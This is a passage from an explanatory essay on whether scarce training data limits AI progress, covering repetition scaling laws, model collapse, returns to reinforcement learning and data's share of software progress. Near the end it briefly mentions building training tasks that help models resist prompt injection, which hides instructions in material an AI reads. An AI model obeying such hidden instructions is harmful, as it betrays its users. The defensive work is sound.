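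Ensembles did better still. In an ensemble, developers train several models separately on the same text and average their predictions. Three models of 300 million parameters each already beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size. One proposed explanation is that a single model tends to rely on one of several useful patterns in the text, and separately trained models happen to pick up different ones.

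Kim and colleagues then estimated how well an ensemble of infinitely many, infinitely large models would perform. The usual method would need 5.17 times as much data to match it, even with unlimited compute. Nobody could run such an ensemble, but a single model of 300 million parameters, trained to imitate an ensemble of eight models, kept 83% of that smaller ensemble's improvement.

The saving in data was larger for specialised text. Kim and colleagues trained an existing model further on web pages about mathematics. An ensemble that used 4 billion tokens outperformed ordinary training on 73 billion, which they count as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency.

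A fivefold saving is substantial, but it happens only once. If compute grows fourfold a year, the Chinchilla rule calls for twice as much text each year, so a factor of 5.17 covers a little under two and a half years. Keeping up for longer would require more improvements of this size. The full saving also may not carry over to datasets tens of thousands of times larger. Kim and colleagues predict from their fitted curves that it would persist as the amount of text grows, but they could not test this at the scale of a leading model.

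Further improvements have appeared in 2026, and the ones researchers have measured are smaller. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, hid random tokens in the training text and had the model predict the next token from what was left, in addition to its normal training. In models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters that already used strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. *q0* (2026) describes a kind of ensemble that needs less compute because it combines snapshots of a single training run instead of models from separate runs. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) describes slowrun, a public benchmark for such methods that allows only 100 million tokens but almost unlimited compute.

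All these methods use extra compute to make up for limited data, but adding chips can't eliminate all the time that compute takes. Training steps must run in sequence because each one starts from the parameters that the last one produced. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that getting the best possible result from a fixed dataset can require too many sequential steps for a developer with a deadline. The experiments covered models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and at most 3 billion tokens. If the same holds for large models, it matters for a scenario in which a new generation of AI has to arrive every few months.

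### Larger models may gain less from repetition

Muennighoff and colleagues used the same value of R* for models of every size, but three studies from 2026 suggest that larger models are at a greater disadvantage when text is scarce.

Xu and colleagues found the problem in the Chinchilla formula, which adds its terms together and so implies that a shortage of text raises the loss of a small model and a large one by the same amount. In their experiments with 100 to 400 million different tokens, the shortage hurt the larger models more.

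Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, using up to 16 passes over the data. They kept the Chinchilla formula, counted repeated tokens as if they were new, and added a penalty for overfitting. The simplest version of the penalty is P × R × N/U, where P is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with each extra pass, and faster when the model is large relative to the amount of unique text. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced the penalty by about 70%, which helps explain why Kim and colleagues needed such high weight decay.

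Based on this formula, Lovelace and colleagues recommend a larger model and fewer passes once the compute budget is big enough, whereas Muennighoff and colleagues had recommended putting most additional compute into more passes. Lovelace and colleagues tested both recommendations with 500 million tokens of text and 2 × 10^19 FLOP of compute. The model that followed Muennighoff and colleagues' formula had 950 million parameters and was trained for seven passes over the text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely candidates it has for each next token, was 19.3. The model that followed the new formula had 2.2 billion parameters, was trained for three passes and reached a better perplexity of 17.7.

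Qin and colleagues examined model size most systematically. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion tokens of new text, followed by up to 120 billion tokens of repeated or paraphrased text. The work took more than 250,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. They kept Muennighoff and colleagues' formula for effective data but let R* depend on the size of the model and on the number of tokens per parameter:

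R* = K × (D/N)^ρ × N^σ

The fitted values for repetition are ln K = 10.93, ρ = −0.42 and σ = −0.41. The exponents ρ and σ are both negative, so R* falls as models grow and also as text per parameter rises.

Take a model with 600 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, which makes 12 billion tokens. Then

ln R* = 10.93 − 0.42 × ln 20 − 0.41 × ln 600,000,000 = 10.93 − 1.26 − 8.29 = 1.38

and R* is about 4.0. However often the developer repeats the 12 billion tokens, they can be worth at most five times as much, or 60 billion. The last term of the Chinchilla formula falls from 0.69 to 0.34, and the total loss falls from 2.71 to 2.36. The model would then typically give the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 11 instead of 1 in 15.

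For a model with 70 billion parameters, again at 20 tokens per parameter, the same calculation gives ln R* = 10.93 − 1.26 − 10.24 = −0.57, so R* is about 0.57. The model's 1.4 trillion training tokens could be worth at most 2.2 trillion. The table shows how much text is worth after a given number of passes, as a multiple of the original amount.

| Total passes | Muennighoff and colleagues, any model size | Qin and colleagues, 600 million parameters | Qin and colleagues, extrapolated to 70 billion |
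|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| Unlimited | 16 | 5.0 | 1.6 |

The last column is much less reliable than the others. The largest model Qin and colleagues trained had 600 million parameters, and 70 billion is over a hundred times that. The result is also very sensitive to σ, for which they give a 95% interval of −0.55 to −0.35. If R* is 4 at 600 million parameters, the uncertainty in σ alone means it could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.75 at 70 billion. To test how well the formula extrapolates, they fitted it only to models with 14 and 30 million parameters and predicted the results for larger ones, up to 600 million. The typical error was about 8% of the loss.

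Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters on four passes through 44 billion tokens. Qin and colleagues' formula implies that its loss should have been about 2% higher than if it had trained on entirely new text. The actual difference was 0.5%. The two teams used different text and training methods, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the formula may be too pessimistic about large models.

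Villalobos and colleagues assumed that repetition multiplies the stock of text by three to five. If the true factor is 1.6, the stock is a third to a half as large as they thought, but text would not run out much sooner. With datasets growing 2.4-fold a year, developers would use all of it nine to sixteen months earlier.

### Paraphrased and mixed text

A developer can also have a language model rewrite each document, then train on the same content in new words. Qin and colleagues used a small model to produce up to 16 versions of each document, in styles such as a table or a list of questions and answers. At 20 tokens per parameter, paraphrasing was clearly better than repetition for models with fewer than about 50 million parameters and clearly worse above about 190 million. They put the crossover at 94 million. The rounded constants in their paper give about 87 million, which is close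 enough to confirm that the calculations above use the formula correctly.

Qin and colleagues expect, by extrapolation, that paraphrasing will become ineffective for models with 7 billion parameters or more. Their conclusion covers only paraphrases written by one small model, with 1.7 billion parameters. A more capable model might add explanations or connections that a paraphrase leaves out, and their experiments don't show how useful such text would be.

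Repetition works better when only part of the text is scarce. Sedova and colleagues, most of them at Apple, did more than 2,000 training runs on mixtures of a small collection, such as German text or mathematical web pages, and plenty of new English text. They could use the scarce text 15 to 20 times before further repetition did harm, because the new text kept the model from overfitting. Larger models overfitted sooner but still achieved the lowest loss. This is encouraging for a developer with a few valuable records of expert work, as long as ordinary text remains plentiful. The largest model in the study had 805 million parameters.

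### What pretraining experiments can't measure

These experiments suggest that pretraining on human text is unlikely to continue at its past pace for many more years. Developers can stretch the text they have by a factor of perhaps two to five, and possibly more in specialised fields, but they would use up that gain within a few years if they kept increasing training text with compute as the Chinchilla rule recommends.

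What this means for capabilities is less clear. Among pretrained models, loss is a good guide to capabilities. Qin and colleagues found that models with the same loss did about equally well on standard tests, whether they had trained on new, repeated or paraphrased text. Kim and colleagues' best ensemble scored 9% higher than their best ordinary model on tests of basic science and common sense. But these are small models answering simple questions, and the experiments don't show how far a model's loss would have to fall before it could, for example, plan a research project.

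The experiments also concern only pretraining, and only the quantity of text, not gaps in its coverage. After pretraining, a developer can use reinforcement learning, and the Chinchilla formula has no term for the gains from it. *Kimi K2*'s developers pretrained it on about as many tokens as Meta had used for Llama 3 more than a year earlier. They then generated a large amount of practice material for AI agents and trained the model further by having it interact with real and simulated environments. Any ability it gained this way did not require a larger supply of human text.

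## Data that AI systems produce for themselves

A developer that runs short of human text can use its models to generate more. Training on unchecked text adds little and can make a model worse. But when a program can check the answers, the developer can use compute to generate many attempts and train the model on the ones that succeed. How far compute can replace human data depends on how many skills can be checked this way and how much the model improves with each extra attempt.

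### AlphaZero and self-play

AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, is the clearest case. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of chess, Go or shogi (Japanese chess) and no human games at all. It learned by playing both sides of every game:

1. A neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win.
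2. Before each move, the program simulates many continuations of the game, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that it has tried less often. This search yields better move probabilities than the network's own.
3. The program chooses a move from these probabilities and plays on to the end, where the rules determine a win (+1), a draw (0) or a loss (−1).
4. Training adjusts the network so that its estimates come closer to the actual result and its move probabilities come closer to the ones from the search.
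5. The improved network plays the next games.

Search lets the program improve on its own play. By looking ahead, the program finds better moves than its first guesses. Training then teaches it to guess those better moves, and the next search starts from the improved guesses.

Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised chips to generate games as training data for AlphaZero and only 64, of a newer type, to train the network. Training took 700,000 steps with 4,096 positions each, or nearly 2.9 billion positions. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours. A single chip would have needed more than two years to generate the games from those four hours. The fully trained version won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and lost none.

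Go and chess suit self-play because their rules can be coded exactly, which lets a program simulate any game without a board or an outside opponent. Each game has a definite result, playing another takes only compute, and a loss harms nobody. Self-play also supplies an opponent of equal strength, so the games are never hopeless or trivial.

Critics of the fast takeover scenario object that scientists have no equivalent of self-play. A Go program can find out which moves are better by playing a copy of itself, because the rules determine who wins. Science has many unknowns and no such rule, so two copies of an artificial scientist can't find out what causes ageing by debating it. The critics add that AlphaZero trained in a few hours only after people had spent much longer developing the method.

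The objection is strong for any science that needs experiments in the outside world. It is weaker for AI research, where a computer can measure many of the results, such as whether a program runs faster or a new training method lowers a model's loss. But testing a training method requires training a model, so even when a computer can score the result automatically, as it can in Go, each trial often takes much more computation than a game of Go.

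### The same loop in mathematics and programming

In mathematics and programming, language models can use a training loop close to AlphaZero's. Checking an answer is usually easier than finding it, so, as Transformer describes, an AI can generate many problems, keep the solutions that pass a check, and use them to train later models. Reinforcement learning also uses the solutions that fail.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used a typical version of reinforcement learning with about 53,000 mathematics problems. The model makes 16 attempts at each problem, and a program gives each attempt 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training program then subtracts the average of the 16 scores from each score. If 4 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones end up with +0.75 and the wrong ones with −0.25.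 Training makes the model more likely to produce the text of attempts with positive scores and less likely to produce the text of the others.

If all 16 attempts at a problem are right, or all 16 are wrong, every score is zero, so the model learns only from problems it solves some of the time. Khatri and colleagues therefore left problems with all-zero scores out of the calculation, and they retired any problem that the model solved at least 90% of the time.

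With more compute, a model can learn from harder problems, but it needs many more attempts at each one. Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt. With 16 attempts, it has only a 1.6% chance of at least one success to learn from. With 1,024 attempts, the chance is 64%. More attempts don't help if the model has no chance of solving the problem.

People still supply most of the problems in such experiments, but a small collection can support a lot of training. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, generated about 1.6 million attempts from 48,000 problems. *Learning from Less* (2026) cites a study of models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in which using each problem up to 25 times worked nearly as well as using new ones. Pretraining text loses value after about four passes, but problems probably stay useful for longer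 because the model writes different attempts each time.

### What happens without a check

If nobody checks a model's output, its mistakes become part of the next model's training data. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes a process called model collapse, in which each generation of models is trained on the last one's output and gradually matches the original data less and less.

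When each model is trained on the output of the one before, rare things disappear first. Suppose one sentence in a thousand mentions a rare event, and a developer samples 1,000 sentences from a model that has learned this frequency perfectly. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the event. If none does, the next model trained on them cannot learn about it, and neither can its successors. Over many generations, the output shrinks towards a few common cases.

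Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this with a language model of 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on real text, had it generate a replacement dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Later models did worse on real text and began to produce sentences that the original would never have generated. But when the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, performance fell only slightly.

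Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that collapse depends heavily on throwing the old data away. They trained successive small language models on children's stories. The models got steadily worse when each model's stories replaced the previous dataset, but stayed as good or improved when the new stories were added to all the earlier data. This weakens the common reading of model collapse as a forecast that AI text on the web would ruin future models.

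They also proved a version of this for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. If each generation's data replaces the last, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, so after ten it is ten times the initial error. If each generation's data is added to the earlier data instead, the first generation contributes the initial error, the second contributes 1/4 of it, the third 1/9 and so on, and the total never passes 1.65 times the initial error.

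Keeping the old data does not fully solve the problem. In the same study, image models trained on accumulating data still got slowly worse and stopped drawing details such as glasses. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation can prevent collapse if the models are well behaved, but that some models collapse even when data accumulates. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that training stays stable only if the share of real data remains high enough.

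Part of the dispute over model collapse is about its definition. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled within five generations and then levelled off. One team called this collapse because the error had risen, and another disagreed because it had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions assume developers delete their real data after every round, and that developers have no reason to do so. They do take the loss of rare cases seriously. This loss leaves gaps in what the data covers, which a developer could miss while average performance looks fine.

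The largest of these experiments on synthetic text for pretraining is more encouraging. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They compared ordinary web pages with web pages that a language model had rewritten and with textbooks that it had written from scratch.

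At the larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rewritten and two-thirds ordinary text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster. AI-written textbooks alone were clearly worse than web pages, and even in mixtures they often hurt smaller training runs, which Kang and colleagues regard as consistent with model collapse. A more capable model did not always produce better training text. Text from a model with 8 billion parameters was better than text from one with 3 billion, but text from one with 70 billion was no better than text from the 8-billion model.

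A leading company might get less than the five- to tenfold gain. The ordinary text in the experiment was unfiltered, and one set of instructions told the rewriting model to produce clear, well-structured English. Some of the benefit may therefore come from cleaning up pages that a company would have removed anyway. Larger models also tolerated less synthetic text, in line with Qin and colleagues' finding that paraphrases lose their value sooner in larger models. Kang and colleagues tested only one round, whereas collapse builds up over several.

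A model retrained on its own output can improve rather than decline if the output is checked. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it 40 times on its own output. The digits degenerated when they went unchecked, but when a verifier rejected poor ones, they became about as sharp as those of a model trained on all 60,000 real images. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which training on a checked selection of synthetic data gave better results than training on the full human-written dataset.

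The additional knowledge in Yi and colleagues' experiment came from the verifier, which limits the method. They proved, again for linear regression, that repeated rounds pull the model towards the verifier's own estimate. If that estimate is slightly wrong, the early gains level off and may reverse.

That limit matters much less in mathematics than in most fields, because a program can check formal proofs against the rules of logic, even for theorems that nobody has proved before. When a language model grades business plans, a system trained on those grades learns the grader's blind spots, and more rounds of training only reproduce them more closely.

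### How much more compute buys

Even with a reliable check, each improvement costs more than the last. Khatri and colleagues measured this in experiments that took more than 400,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's GB200 chips. They describe the results with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of correct attempts on problems held back from training, and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. R₀ is the starting value of R, A is the ceiling R approaches, M is the compute at which R has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

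For example, a model that starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 60% and B equal to 1, would get 40% right when C equals M. Quadrupling the compute would raise its score to 52%, quadrupling it again to 57.6%, and a third time to 59.4%.

In their longest run, Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 chip-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. Their best method had an estimated performance ceiling of 61%. Many popular refinements changed only how quickly a model approached its ceiling, but some changes raised it. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write longer solutions and starting from a larger model also raised it. The larger model overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the compute.

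The formula applies to a fixed model and a fixed set of problems. Khatri and colleagues left open how adding more problems would change the ceiling, which is the main question about a data limit.

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord reached a gloomier estimate from charts OpenAI had published of its reasoning models. He compared using more compute for reinforcement learning during training with using more for inference, which means letting the finished model think longer about each question. On AIME, a mathematics contest for school students, a hundredfold increase in inference compute typically raised scores from 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised them only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

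Ord then compared this with pretraining, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much compute as the last. Other researchers had estimated that matching such a step with inference takes about a thousandfold increase in inference compute. Since reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as inference, Ord concluded that it would need about a millionfold increase.

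The gains from reinforcement learning up to 2025 took little extra compute because developers had started out using almost none for it. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the amount used for pretraining. Once the two are equal, the next tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times that amount. Ord judged in October 2025 that leading companies were near that point, with room for perhaps one more tenfold increase that would add relatively little to the total.

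A likely reason for the poor returns is that a model learns so little from each attempt. Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that late in pretraining, each token gives the model about 3 bits of new information. In reinforcement learning, the model may write 10,000 tokens and then find out only whether it succeeded, which gives it at most 1 bit, or 30,000 times less per token. If the model succeeds only 1% of the time, an attempt gives it just 0.08 bits on average. The longest tasks can take a million tokens, so the model learns even less per token from them.

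These figures are upper limits on what the model could learn, and Ord warns against relying on them too heavily. Information about whether a solution works is also more useful than the exact wording of a careless web comment. A constant handicap would make reinforcement learning need more compute, but its returns would diminish faster only if the handicap grew during training, which may happen as tasks get longer.

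Ord's millionfold figure is a rough guess. OpenAI had removed the compute figures from its best-known chart, most of the training data came from a single contest, and the estimate assumes that training methods stay the same. Khatri and colleagues' results show how much difference a better method or a larger starting model can make.

Newer measurements also find diminishing returns but disagree about whether improvement has a ceiling. Cheng and colleagues fitted two curves to the first 200 steps of a training run. One was S-shaped, and the other gained the same amount from each doubling of compute without levelling off. Both fitted almost equally well. When the researchers continued to step 350, a model that had practised only mathematics stayed closer to the curve without a ceiling, while one that had practised mathematics and programming began to level off. A company watching the early part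 of a run may therefore be unable to tell how much improvement is left.

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) measured skill with an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players, and found no levelling off. The rating rose steadily with each tenfold increase in compute, and the trend held when the researchers extrapolated it by up to a factor of 100. The choice of measure explains some of the disagreement, because a test score has to flatten before it reaches 100%, while an Elo rating has no maximum. But the choice of measure doesn't explain a ceiling of 61%.

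### The mathematics results of 2026

Mathematics has since become the best evidence of how far AI can go in a field with automatic checking. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents working under one researcher wrote it in 11 days, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). In October, Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that its agents had written a complete computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which takes about 15,000 pages in its human version.

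Those projects put existing human proofs into a form that a computer can check, but other results were new. OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard optimisation problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that the proof came with a version for the proof checker Lean. In November, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

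When a model writes a new proof and a proof checker accepts it, the proof is also new training data that no person had been able to supply. This makes it hard to argue that a model trained on human writing can never get past what humans know.

Unlike AlphaZero, which started from the rules alone, these models had already learned from human mathematics in pretraining. The results also don't show how much of the ability came from training on checked answers and how much from running many agents for a long time. Dozens of agents working for eleven days use a great deal of inference, which Ord expected to be the source of most further gains. A proof checker also can't assess which theorems are worth proving, so it can't teach the judgment that a research programme needs.

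### Whether practice in one field helps in others

Cheng and colleagues trained two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters and Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion, on the same mathematics problems to test whether the training would also help in other fields. If it did, developers could train on fields where answers are easy to check and improve the model in the rest with little extra work. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many tasks in other fields, one got better while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen3's training improved its programming but did not bring general gains.

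The researchers also tested whether practice had widened the range of problems the models could solve, by counting the problems each model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. Practice usually raised the success rate on a single attempt but reduced the number of problems solved within 1,024. The models had become more reliable on problems they could already solve, but they no longer solved some that they had previously solved only rarely. This leaves a model with fewer hard problems to learn from in the next round.

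There were exceptions. On a puzzle called BoxNet, which Qwen3 could rarely solve before its mathematics training, the success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts.

Cheng and colleagues compared the methods that Qwen3 used on 240 questions before and after training, using 16 answers per question each time. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the answers after training used a method that did not appear in the earlier answers. For one programming question, all 16 earlier answers compared every pair of items, while 11 of the 16 later ones used a faster search. Such methods may not be new to the model, since a larger sample of earlier answers might have included them.

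In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay, Ord suggests that reinforcement learning deepens a system's abilities but narrows their range. DeepMind had hoped that a program trained on one Atari video game would learn others more easily, but the training usually made it worse at them. AlphaZero's creators trained a separate copy for each board game. Pretraining, by contrast, covered every subject people write about, so GPT-3 and GPT-4 had abilities that surprised even their makers. Ord expects fewer such surprises as reinforcement learning makes up a larger share of training.

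Cheng and colleagues' results support a milder version of this. Practice in one field sometimes helps in another, but nobody can yet predict where. Their models were small and their training was short, and a leading company trains on a much wider range of tasks. But if a model's breadth has to come from the range of tasks it trains on, someone has to build those tasks.

### What it costs to build the tasks

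According to Transformer, AI companies' spending on data from outside suppliers rose to billions of dollars a year within about two years. The companies also spend tens of billions on compute and use some of it to generate data. Transformer reports guesses that this share is around 20%, which would add billions more in data spending for each company.

The supply of human experts may be a bigger constraint than money. Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, told Transformer that the company's work building reinforcement learning environments for several leading AI companies depends heavily on such experts. One of its projects trains models to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material an AI reads. The tasks have to come from people who are very good at these attacks, and few such people are available to hire. McIntyre says this could change, but for now, "if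 you try to do it too quickly, you'll just produce slop".

McIntyre speaks for only one company, which has some interest in describing expert work as scarce because it sells that work. But his account fits the difference between mathematics and most other work. A single proof checker can score proofs in every branch of mathematics, so adding another problem takes little extra work once the checker exists. A task in computer security or accounting often needs its own simulated setting and scoring rules, and an expert has to make sure that a model can't score well by doing the job badly.

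## How much past software progress came from better data

Researchers usually forecast an intelligence explosion by taking the rate at which AI software has improved and estimating how much faster it would improve with automated researchers. They often call the past trend "algorithmic progress", though developers improved their training data as well as their training methods over those years. Forethought accepts that data quality may account for much of the trend its own forecasts extend. If data becomes much harder to improve once an explosion begins, those forecasts are too aggressive.

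Some improvements in data can happen only once. A developer who switches from ordinary web pages to the most useful 2% of the web gets a better model for the same compute, but can't make that switch again. Each better algorithm is also a one-time gain, but nobody knows how many are left to find, and the web is known to be limited.

### How to measure software progress

Researchers express software progress as a multiple. If reaching a certain test score took 10^25 FLOP one year and 10^24 the next, progress was tenfold, whether it came from better algorithms or better data.

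Anson Ho reviewed the published estimates of software progress for Epoch AI in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Ho's best guess is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Over three years, the low end would reduce the compute needed to train a given capability 8-fold, and the high end 125,000-fold.

The range is so wide partly because developers rarely say how much compute they used. Some researchers choose a capability level, find the models that reached it over time, and fit a line to the fall in training compute. Such lines often depend on a handful of models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models alone would imply a 244-million-fold gain per year. The figure in the title of MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually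 be 60× per Year* comes from one way of summarising many such lines, but the median line shows only a 16-fold gain.

In 2024, Ho and colleagues fit one statistical model to many language models at once and estimated software progress at 3-fold a year, with a 95% interval from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. They assumed that all developers have equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill later showed that the estimate depends heavily on this assumption. If the developers with the best software also train the largest models, the calculation attributes some of the software's effect to compute and understates software progress. It overstates progress if the best software belongs to developers with less compute, and Ho concedes that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the 2024 estimate.

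Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, complicates the measurement further. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and needed only 3% of the compute. This apparent 33-fold gain leaves out the compute that went into the larger model. Distillation also mainly reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities, while an intelligence explosion requires new ones.

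### The case that most of it was data

At Ho's rate of 10-fold a year, software would have improved about a million-fold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model. Yet the two have fairly similar designs. Beren Millidge offered an explanation in an August 2025 blog post, where he argued that most of what is called algorithmic progress is progress in data.

Millidge's main example is a comparison of two open models, Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's newer Qwen3. They have almost the same architecture and training setup, but Qwen3 performs far better, which Millidge attributes to its training data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the benchmarks. Llama 2 can probably recall more obscure web content, such as old forum posts,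 but the benchmarks don't test this.

AI developers' spending on data also suggests that better data made a significant difference. Millidge estimated that Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI developers.

The comparison doesn't isolate data quality, because Qwen3's dataset was also much larger, and training on more text takes more compute. Millidge called the argument "theoretically just vibes" and acknowledged some important new methods, above all reinforcement learning with automatic scoring. But that method also depends on suitable tasks.

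Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open Tülu 3 models, reached a similar view in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025), an essay on why *AI 2027* would not come true. Lambert explained that AI companies use benchmarks as training goals. They pay up to millions of dollars for new data that looks practically identical to the test questions, though they don't train on the questions themselves. A benchmark score can therefore rise sharply within a year while the model improves little at anything else. If so, part of the measured software progress comes from collecting data for the tested skills one by one, and is weak evidence of how fast AI would improve at a skill that nobody has collected data for.

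### Old and new models on old and new data

Millidge proposed testing this directly by training an old and a new model design on both an old and a new dataset, all with the same compute. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published a larger version of this experiment on the Dwarkesh Podcast's website in September 2026.

For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose one published model recipe (the architecture and training settings) and one public collection of text. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The first collection, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The last, UltraFineWeb, comes from scrapes of the whole web, filtered by a program that predicts which text will make a model better. They trained all 49 combinations with 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP and repeated part of the experiment with budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP.

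The models' losses couldn't be compared directly, because each model had learned to predict a different kind of text. The comparison instead used ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, to calculate how much less compute a newer recipe or dataset needed to match an older one's score. At 10^19 FLOP, better data had made training 12.0 times as efficient, a gain of 51% a year, and better recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient, a gain of 24% a year.

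If the two gains were independent, they would multiply to about 44-fold. When Patel and Han compared the 2019 recipe and data with the 2025 recipe and data, they found a joint gain of 57% a year, or only about 15-fold over the six years. The gains evidently overlap, so we can't assign data an exact share of the total, but data made the larger difference.

The result also depends on the choice of test. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, computer code, patents and court opinions, did much worse than models trained on the older and simpler OpenWebText. The benchmark questions are in ordinary English, and training on patents does little to improve a small model's score on them. The ranking might well be different on a programming test.

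Patel and Han's largest training budget was about 50 million times smaller than the pretraining budget of a leading model. They warn that data quality may matter less for larger models. A small model has little capacity, so poor text crowds out good text, while a large model has room for both. Small experiments also understate the benefit of work on model design, much of which keeps very large training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory. For both reasons, the experiment probably overstates data's share of progress in leading models.

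*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tested whether choosing good text still helps when compute is plentiful. It applied five common filters to a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, and the strictest kept only 2.1% of the text. With little compute, the unfiltered text produced the worst models. But models with at least 330 million parameters that made enough passes over the text reached a lower loss with the unfiltered sample than with any filtered version. Large models even benefited from extra documents whose words were in random order, presumably because a scrambled page still shows which words belong to the same topic.

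The larger the collection of text, the more compute it takes before filtering stops helping. Mohri and colleagues estimate that for a version of Common Crawl with 240 trillion tokens, training on unfiltered text would overtake training on text selected by one widely used filter at about 10^30 FLOP. That is 2,000 times the compute they believe the largest pretraining runs use. Filtering should therefore remain useful to leading developers for years, although its benefit may shrink.

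This also makes the supply of text somewhat less fixed. Villalobos and colleagues counted only 10% to 40% of web text as usable. A developer could get some use out of the rest, but only with an enormous amount of compute.

Patel and Han stress that most of their datasets are different selections from the same Common Crawl. Developers got much of the 12-fold gain by selecting better data from a fixed stock, and there is a limit to how much selection can improve. The experiment left out synthetic data and work by paid experts, which could add to the stock. It also covered only pretraining, and Patel and Han attribute much of the progress of the last two years to reinforcement learning.

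### Gains that grow with compute

Better data is only one explanation for fast progress with few visible inventions. Another is that some algorithms save more compute in larger training runs. A company that keeps adding chips therefore gains more and more from an old invention, and the usual methods count those gains as new software progress.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for algorithms that could explain a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, which implies that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They took a small transformer, the design that nearly all language models have used since its invention in 2017, and replaced its newer features with older ones. None of the newer features had even doubled the model's efficiency.

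They then compared transformers with the leading earlier design, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), training both in many sizes up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss.

For each design, Gundlach and colleagues fitted a formula of the form

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

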